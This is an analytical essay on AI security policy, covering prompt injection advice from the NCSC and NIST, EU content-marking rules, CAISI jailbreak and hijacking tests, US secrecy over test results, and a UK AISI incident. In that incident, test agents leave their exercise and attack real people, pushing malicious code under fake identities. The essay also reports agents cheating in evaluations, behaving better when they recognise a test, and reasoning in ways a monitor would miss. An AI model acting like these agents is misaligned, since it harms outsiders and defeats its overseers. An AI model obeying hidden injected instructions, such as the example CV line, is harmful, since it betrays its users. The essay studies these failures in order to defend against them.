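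A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as one run of text, with no strict separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV, and the model may follow it. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to prioritise their instructions over any in the CV. Both measures help, but the model processes the marks as more text, so they influence its output without guaranteeing that it ignores the hidden sentence.

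David C's confidence varies within the post. He calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, then says there is "a good chance" of this, and elsewhere says without qualification that the risk can't be mitigated. The hedged versions fit his evidence better, because his argument applies to current language models and somebody might one day design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. The news site The Record kept the hedge in its headline, *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

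The two posts differ more in emphasis than in evidence, since David C suspected in 2023 that the flaw was inherent and reported no new tests in 2025. The 2023 post compared language models to beta software, which is normally followed by a finished version, so a company that took the comparison literally could have connected its chatbot to customers' accounts as soon as the technology seemed mature. After the 2025 post, a company can no longer justify doing that. David C also considers the problem urgent because he fears that language models will repeat the pattern of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built vulnerable databases into much of the web, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about better habits. The second time could be worse, because companies could at least fix the flaw behind SQL injection.

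### Limiting what a compromised model can do

If an attacker may always be able to take control of the model, the developer's most useful question is what the attacker could then do with it. David C passes on a rule from a discussion on social media that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more power than that outsider. For example, a model that summarises emails from strangers should not be able to use any tool that a stranger couldn't. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", which many companies want because the agents can read a message and act on it.

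*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues for controlling a model's actions instead of its words. If a company can list the harmful actions in advance, and a monitor sees every action before it happens and can stop it, the monitor can block every harmful action and no others. This is true even if no program could have predicted the action from the model's text. A bank could use such a monitor to stop its chatbot from paying any new recipient. The guarantee doesn't hold when the harm lies in the content of a message, because a monitor can block all outgoing emails but can't reliably pick out the misleading ones.

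The same work includes a formula that shows why limiting the damage is effective. Let α be the share of requests that come from an attacker, σ the chance that an attack succeeds, and λ the smallest loss from a success. The expected loss per request is then at least α × σ × λ, however well the system handles everybody else. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives a million requests a month, one in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and half of the attacks succeed and cost £100,000 each. The bank should expect to lose £500,000 a month. A better filter that halved the success rate would reduce the expected loss to £250,000, while capping the chatbot's payments so that a successful attack cost £100 would reduce it to £500.

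These figures are invented, and real losses are harder to cap when an attacker steals information instead of money. But they show how the two bodies' advice fits together. Red teams and updates reduce σ, while the NCSC's restrictions on what the model can do and the quick recovery NIST recommends reduce λ.

### Who can use the advice

These statements are most useful to software developers, who decide which tools a model can use and whether a fixed rule checks any payment it tries to make. Security teams have less control over the design, but David C suggests that they log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and investigate failed attempts to use a tool, because an attacker will probably need several tries. Managers have the hardest job because they may have to decide not to use a language model at all.

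David C and NIST offer ordinary users very little, because they were writing for professionals. Yet Vassilev and colleagues observe that when an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, the victim is often the person using the model. The bank customer in David C's example only asked a question about spending. Customers can't inspect the chatbot's permissions, and a warning that the flaw may be permanent doesn't help them tell a well-designed chatbot from a dangerous one.

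Users could apply the NCSC's reasoning to their own choices, for instance by not giving bank account access to an assistant that reads emails from strangers. Neither of David C's posts explains this for the public. The 2025 NIST guide mentions public education as one way to inform users of the risks, but leaves it to others. The 2024 snake-oil remark is still the most usable sentence for a lay reader, but it only helps with companies that promise perfect security.

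### A European duty to combine techniques

NIST and the NCSC could only advise, but the European Union has turned a similar admission about a different safeguard, the marking of AI-generated content, into obligations. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, to help companies comply.

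The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that, according to the code, no single technique for marking content that might circulate online could meet all four requirements at the time of publication. NIST's 2025 guide also found no watermark that works in all circumstances, and cited proofs that there are limits to how robust watermarks can be.

The law asks only for what is feasible, but companies that sign the code of practice must use at least two layers of marking where necessary (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, describes the two main layers as digitally signed metadata, which is a tamper-evident record attached to the file, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. If somebody strips out the metadata, the watermark may survive. Signatories must also let the public check content for these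 marks free of charge. By 2 February 2027, they must have a way to direct people to the right detector, so that nobody has to try every company's tool.

A second layer adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same images as the first. Suppose metadata is missing from 30% of images and the watermark is unreadable in 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 3% of images (0.3 × 0.1). If every image with an unreadable watermark also lacks metadata, both fail in 10%, and the metadata has added nothing. Accidental losses may well be close to independent, but someone trying to deceive will try to remove both. Two layers should therefore work better against careless copying than against deliberate fraud.

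The code is voluntary, but the marking requirement is law whether or not a company signs. The European Commission warns that companies using other methods will have to show that these are adequate. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the code separates what signatories "will" do from what they "may" do or are "encouraged" to do. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that signatories also commit to testing their marking and detection before they put a system on the market.

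The drafters found that no single technique was good enough yet. The Commission's AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, so officials will have to reconsider that finding. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to judge how often either mark survives in practice.

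## UK AI Security Institute: reporting a failure in its own testing

AISI had previously reported that it could bypass companies' safeguards on every system it tested. On 4 August 2026, it reported that its own safeguards had failed. *Incident Report* (2026), a blog post with a longer technical report attached, explains what went wrong when AISI tested the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves over many steps.

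The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

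### What AISI admitted

AISI had given the agents open access to the internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the most valuable admission in the post, because other testers could easily be making the same mistake and nobody outside AISI could have discovered AISI's.

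AISI also had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The agent in the most serious case was still running when somebody publicly warned that its code was malicious, so an outsider seems to have noticed the attack before AISI did.

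In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave the agents instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI acknowledged that this mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs with the right instructions.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone either. It explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, needed this instruction. AISI had therefore relied on that training more than the evidence justified, a mistake its published findings are supposed to help others avoid. It also had a recent reason to doubt the training, having reported on 21 July, a week before the alert, that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in an exercise is much milder than attacking an outsider, but it shows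 that the models would not always do tasks in the intended way.

### What AISI said in its defence

As AISI stressed, no model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates agents from AISI's other systems. AISI also found no agent that had tried. The sandbox protected AISI, but it did not protect the people the agents contacted, because AISI had connected the agents to the internet and they could reach those people without escaping.

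AISI also defended the set-up as normal. It called internet access "standard in our cyber testing" and its configuration common practice in the field. Later in the same post, it wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls "in all other evaluations". These statements may both be true, depending on what "other" means, but readers can't tell whether this evaluation followed AISI's usual practice. If it did, earlier tests may have gone wrong in the same way without anyone noticing. AISI said it was auditing those tests. If this evaluation was an exception, readers would want to know who approved it.

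AISI made a better point when it noted that the public can't buy these models with the filters switched off, so ordinary chatbot users have little reason to fear that their assistant will do the same. However, AISI twice called the test a "controlled evaluation", which overstates how controlled it was, since the agents could reach strangers and nobody was watching them.

### No harm found

AISI acknowledged that it did not know how likely such behaviour was in other settings, or whether and when the agents understood that the people they were targeting were real.

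AISI was careful at first about ruling out real-world harm, but later made a stronger claim. In August, it wrote that its investigations had "not evidenced" any real-world harm. The technical report added "to the best of our knowledge", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. On 23 October, when it announced the results of a follow-up investigation, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". It may have learned more in the meantime.

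It also depends on what counts as harm. Strangers had to deal with deceptive messages from a government body's test. According to a diagram from the technical report, reproduced by Willison, one stranger suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI classed effects of this kind as limited and contained.

The incidents were contained because people who didn't know they were part of a government safety test were careful. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A more capable agent or a more tired maintainer could have led to a different outcome under the same safeguards.

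Only part of AISI's advice to organisations follows from this. It told them to be cautious about code from outsiders, the precaution that had worked. It also encouraged them to sign up for the NCSC's free warning service, make cyber security a board responsibility, and require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a British certificate of basic security. Those measures are sensible for a company, but someone who maintains a small software project may have no board or suppliers.

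### Ten runs out of 122

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 14%, so a true rate anywhere in that range would fit the result reasonably well.

But the average combines very different models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
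|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five, which is much more worrying than the overall figure. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because 44 runs without an incident are still compatible with a rate of almost 7%.

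The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the extreme case, several of Mythos 5's nine runs could trace back to one agent's first step, leaving AISI with far fewer than nine separate examples. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty, and nobody can say by how much without knowing which runs influenced which.

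The rate also changes with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7%, and two other models never did. Within a few months, the same institute had produced rates of 0%, 8%, 21% and 60%, any of which could be quoted as the rate of "AI agents attacking strangers".

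### What AISI did next

AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, before publishing. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and informed the users it had interacted with. AISI wrote that it had also contacted other affected parties. Because it published a week after the alert, it had to admit that its investigation was unfinished.

AISI promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor in real time, and review how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC. It had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in the meantime and could now resume most of its testing. AISI described these changes as the first phase of the work.

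So far the public has only AISI's word that the changes are adequate. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident, and that the two organisations were still deciding the scope. By the autumn, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR. No review seems to have appeared by early December.

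An outside review could be very important, as Anthropic's experience that summer shows. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. AISI's count of 19 is probably more reliable, because it had only 122 runs to check and used expert readers as well as automated scanning, but AISI was also checking its own work.

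### Did the agent know that the people were real?

The follow-up investigation addressed one of the questions AISI had left open in August. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, starting from a summary of the agent's work up to that point. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached a real person. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 clues or outright statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

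When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, with about four of these edits in place, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

AISI admits that it never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. If the reconstruction is a fair guide, such an instruction would probably have prevented most of the attacks, but not all. With 25 runs, the interval around the 12% figure is about 4% to 30%. The researchers point out that the instruction would normally appear in the prompt, not in a summary of past work, and a model might follow it more reliably in the prompt.

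They also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and catalogued 15 kinds of bad reasoning in the answers. The most common, in 90% of the answers, was to treat the project's file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was not real, though plenty of human programmers have such a file. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that their evidence comes largely from the model's own account of its thinking.

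Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders rarely or not at all in the 100 simulated exercises. The researchers did not attribute this to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

The findings also raise doubts about monitoring, one of the two repairs AISI promised. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A network control that blocks an outside website works regardless of the agent's reasoning, so the tighter internet controls are the more dependable repair.

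A later AISI publication, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), cites the incident as evidence that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend.

### Praise, surprise and suspicion

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed AISI's publication of the exact prompt it gave the agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done after their own incidents. Having the prompt allowed him to disagree with AISI. He thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any, so the wording of the task deserved more of the blame.

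Willison recommended the technical report but was surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access. Since the filters were also disabled, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, but AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe.

The harshest reactions came from readers commenting under Schneier's post. One dismissed talk of runaway AI as a way for large companies to avoid responsibility for what their products do. Another asked what gave any organisation the right to run tests that attack other people, and hoped somebody would sue. The first complaint is unfair to much of AISI's post, which is often self-critical. But when AISI explained the causes, it put the agent's persistence first and its own decision to allow open internet access third.

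Some headlines further obscured AISI's responsibility. The trade magazine Civil Service World's headline, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reads as if AISI had found a problem that someone else caused. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) named the two companies, although AISI had chosen the settings and run the test. Willison wrote more bluntly that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". CyberScoop, a security news site, noted that AISI's post was unsigned. AISI admitted that someone had let a risk judgement go out of date, but readers don't know who that was.

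In September AISI appeared to lose some of its access to new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their latest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A US official gave a reason unrelated to AISI's disclosure of its testing failure, saying that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic worked closely with AISI on the follow-up investigation, even though AISI had attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's model.

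### Is an admission better evidence than an accusation?

People tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker. When AISI reports a jailbreak in a company's model, the report may strain AISI's relations with that company, but it also shows that AISI's testers are good at their job. An institute that cared only about its reputation might publish the same finding, but it would be less keen to announce that its own experiment had targeted members of the public.

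A self-protective body would be less willing than an honest one to disclose a failure in its own testing, especially if it could keep the failure quiet. Suppose a reader thinks AISI is equally likely to be honest or self-protective, and that an honest body would disclose such a failure 90% of the time and a self-protective one 30%. The disclosure should then raise the reader's confidence in AISI's honesty from 50% to 75% (0.9 ÷ 1.2). If the failure was likely to come out anyway, a self-protective body might disclose it 80% of the time, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

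The percentages are invented, but AISI's situation was closer to the second case. The agents had acted on a public website, where a stranger had already raised the alarm, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents five days earlier. AISI's admission is therefore modest evidence of honesty. Its inclusion of the outdated risk judgement, the faulty instructions and the full prompt is better evidence, because AISI could have left out these details, which gave critics the means to blame it.

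To be trustworthy, a body that tests dangerous systems has to be competent at containing them as well as honest. The incident counts against AISI's competence, however well AISI described what happened. The admission gives readers some reason to believe AISI's next set of test results, but it doesn't show the maintainer of a software project that AISI's next agent will stay inside the exercise. That depends on whether the new network controls work.

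## United States: AI test results withheld from the public

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, named every model in a comparison it published in September 2025, three months before AISI reported jailbreaks in models it did not name. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

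CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, the use of prompt injection to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

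Unlike AISI's anonymous chart, these results could help a company choose a model. But the announcement made the American models look safer than the tests could establish. The 8% applies to one common technique. AISI's experts, who had hours to develop their own attacks, got past the safeguards of every system they tested. NIST reported the hijacking result only as a ratio, which could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He did not mention that the American models had also complied with some malicious requests.

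### Public criticism for DeepSeek, private feedback for OpenAI

CAISI handled weaknesses in American models differently. When its predecessor signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST said it planned to give the companies feedback on how to make their models safer. In one result described by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. The flaws could sometimes have let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user, and CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic then published blog posts about their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

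There are good reasons for this difference. OpenAI could fix its product for every customer in a day, so earlier publicity would mainly have helped attackers. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a public warning was probably the only way to reach people who had already downloaded them.

CAISI's orders better explain why it left OpenAI to decide how much to tell the public once the flaws were fixed. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI also had to assess American systems, but NIST mentions no matching duty to publish the results. So CAISI was more open about the Chinese models because the government had asked it to be.

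US AISI and UK AISI had published test results for an American model in December 2024, under President Biden, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes no later evaluation devoted to an American model, but the list is incomplete. It also omits CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

CAISI has also published results that favor a Chinese model over an American one. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It published no safeguard results for V4 Pro.

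### The executive order and the reported instruction

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He cited "national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, attributed the order to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves and at scale.

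Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's cyber security agency, to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that if a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners". Developers take part voluntarily. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so even a model's developer has no guarantee of seeing its results.

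All of this is official policy, but the account of what happened to CAISI comes from unnamed sources. On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* cited them in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The *Journal*'s sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and told the newspaper that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

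On the same day, NIST announced Vassilev's proof that any company's guardrails can fail. NIST's own testing centre, however, had reportedly lost permission to tell the public which companies' guardrails had failed, and how easily.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science and technology director on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited the *Journal*'s article, which seems to be how he learned of the instruction.

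### What CAISI went on publishing

If officials ordered a halt, it was only partial. On 17 July, five weeks after the *Journal*'s story, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and is a good example of how to describe a safeguard that partly works.

CAISI's testers gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. They then gave it ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software flaws, without openly malicious framing, and it never refused. Anyone who saw only the results for malicious requests would have thought the safeguard fairly strong. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove its refusals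 altogether, however well it resists jailbreaks.

On 23 July, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of another Chinese model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network that had no active defenders. On average it reached step 17, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. The testers did not name those American models in their written results. Six days earlier, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had named Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beside their scores.

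The public has had no report devoted to an American model since 2024. The Associated Press (AP) overstated this in November when it wrote that the centre, by then called CAISSI, "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list includes a still later item on a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as well as guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

The reported instruction may therefore have mattered most for reports CAISI had not yet written. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes agreements under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government models with few or no guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to do in 2024. Through these agreements, CAISI was about to learn much more about American models, but its freedom to publish was now in doubt.

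*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, reports other concerns about the centre. It had no permanent leader, as one director had lost the job within days of starting in April and the next resigned after a few months. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

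### Sixty withheld pages

Trump's order also required the government to finish a framework for the voluntary reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that, according to a White House official, the government had met the deadline, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who expected only the participating companies to see the details. The framework was still secret when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September.

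Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) reported the group's complaint that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group argued that the framework had no legal basis and asked for documents that would show what authority the government relied on.

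The government replied on 30 October that every record it had found was exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what it refused to release:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber security information; legal and executive privilege |
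| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Legal and executive privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; the same information-sharing law; commercial confidentiality |

The government refused disclosure, writing that it could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Unlike the reported instruction to CAISI, this refusal and its reasons are official. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the reasons were valid.

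In the list of refusals, the messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore deciding who could have early access to a powerful model before they had finished the rules for doing so.

### The case for secrecy

The government has a serious argument for withholding test results. Its testers measure how well a model can attack computer networks and how readily it complies with requests to do so. An adversary could use a ranking of those results to choose a model for an attack, identify the weakest safeguards, and decide which company's technology is most worth stealing. Without the ranking, the adversary would have to run the tests itself, which takes time and money and might alert the company.

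Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. If defenders need those months to repair their systems, withholding test results is valuable even if it delays attackers only briefly. Withholding a result, unlike publishing it, can also be reversed if officials have been too cautious.

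Keeping the test questions secret also prevents developers from training their models to pass the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are private, it looked about eight months behind. CAISI got this benefit while still publishing the scores, so the benefit doesn't justify classifying them.

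The government's treatment of Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with its argument. Four days before the date by which the model's maker planned to let anyone download it, CAISI publicly reported that it would help with cyber attacks. One can defend this decision, since Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best American models and its users would soon be able to remove its safeguards anyway. American companies can still repair their models' safeguards, which is a good reason to keep a weakness secret until the company has fixed it. OpenAI took one business day to do this for ChatGPT Agent. Other repairs may take much longer, but the argument does not justify keeping a weakness secret forever once it has been fixed.

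Withholding test results also achieves less when other testers publish theirs. AISI had already reported that GPT-5.5's safeguards failed, and FAR.AI had reported the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's. An adversary can read both reports, so withholding the American results on these models hides only what CAISI found beyond them.

The argument for withholding the framework is weaker still. Officials might reasonably hide the exact threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, because a developer could adjust its model to score just below it. It is much less clear how an attacker would benefit from knowing who makes the decision, what a company has to hand over, or which law allows the government to ask. The government relied on privilege to withhold the draft order, the record it cited on legal authority, and did not claim that releasing it would endanger national security.

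### What developers, buyers and researchers lose

Budd accepted much of the security case, praising the NSA's expertise and agreeing that foreign states might steal or sabotage American models. He still wanted CAISI to publish its findings, because this helps researchers build on each other's work and helps businesses avoid unsafe products. He cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek as an example, and reports of that kind have continued. The same reasoning applies to American models, which American businesses are presumably even more likely to use.

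Most of those businesses can't try 30 jailbreaks on each model they are considering. Rothrock (2026), who heads a company that builds AI litigation software for lawyers, backed Protect Democracy's lawsuit in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*. Without a common official test, such a company has to compare safety claims from developers who each choose their own tests, as DeepSeek did for its claims about its models' abilities. Private and foreign testers fill part of the gap, but they don't necessarily have CAISI's access to unreleased models.

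AP compared the centre with the American road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison shows how useful a shared baseline can be, but airport screening is a closer parallel because attackers could exploit the test results. Officials kept screening failure rates secret until somebody leaked them.

Classification also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider checks either judgement. When AISI published the prompt behind its testing failure, Schneier could use it to dispute AISI's explanation. Nobody outside the government can do that with a classified test. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies have undermined trust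 in its capacity to oversee AI. The public cannot judge whether that distrust is fair if the results are secret.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An independent check could catch errors without informing adversaries, but it would not help a buyer choose between two models.

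Buyers may also mistake the government's silence for approval. They know that the government reviews some models before release and sometimes intervenes. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to government-approved users. When a model later goes on general sale, a customer could easily assume that officials tested its safeguards and were satisfied, but its developer may have declined a review. Even if officials did review it, the classified tests measure how well a model can carry out cyber attacks, not whether a customer's chatbot will resist a jailbreak.

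The lack of a bad report is evidence of strong safeguards only if the tester publishes the bad results it finds. As an invented example, suppose that half of all models have weak safeguards, and that a tester publicly identifies 80% of the weak ones and never wrongly names a strong one. Out of 100 models, 60 then have no bad report, and ten of those are weak, so a buyer who picks one of the 60 has a 17% chance of getting weak safeguards. If the tester stops publishing, all 100 models have no bad report and the chance rises to 50%. A buyer who still assumes 17% would underestimate the risk by a factor of three. Officials could prevent this mistake without revealing any results by stating publicly that a model's release does not mean they have found it safe.

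### The Pentagon's old test reports

The US Department of Defense has made a similar security argument about information that was already public. On 30 July 2026 it removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports by its independent weapons-testing office from public view, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports* (2026), a summary of a Federal News Network story. Officials feared that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine details in the reports and work out classified facts about American weapons.

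The fear is plausible, because one report might mention a delay and another a failed component, and an AI system that reads all 25 years of reports together could notice a pattern that no single report reveals. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any public record, since AI can combine almost any of them. The Pentagon said it would still meet its legal reporting duties. Critics objected that Congress and independent researchers would find it harder to oversee weapons programmes at a time when the department was also cutting oversight staff.

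Removing old reports is also less effective than never publishing them. Foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to save copies, so the removal is likely to hinder an American researcher who starts looking now more than it hinders those services.

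## Airport screening: failure rates kept secret, then leaked

Secrecy about tests of American airport security is openly stated policy, unlike the reported halt to CAISI's reports. Somebody leaked a failure rate in 2015, so there is some evidence of what happens when such a number becomes public.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags at about 450 US airports. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose inspector general is an internal watchdog that also reports to Congress. The inspector general's staff pose as passengers, go through checkpoints with mock bombs or weapons, and record whether anyone stops them.

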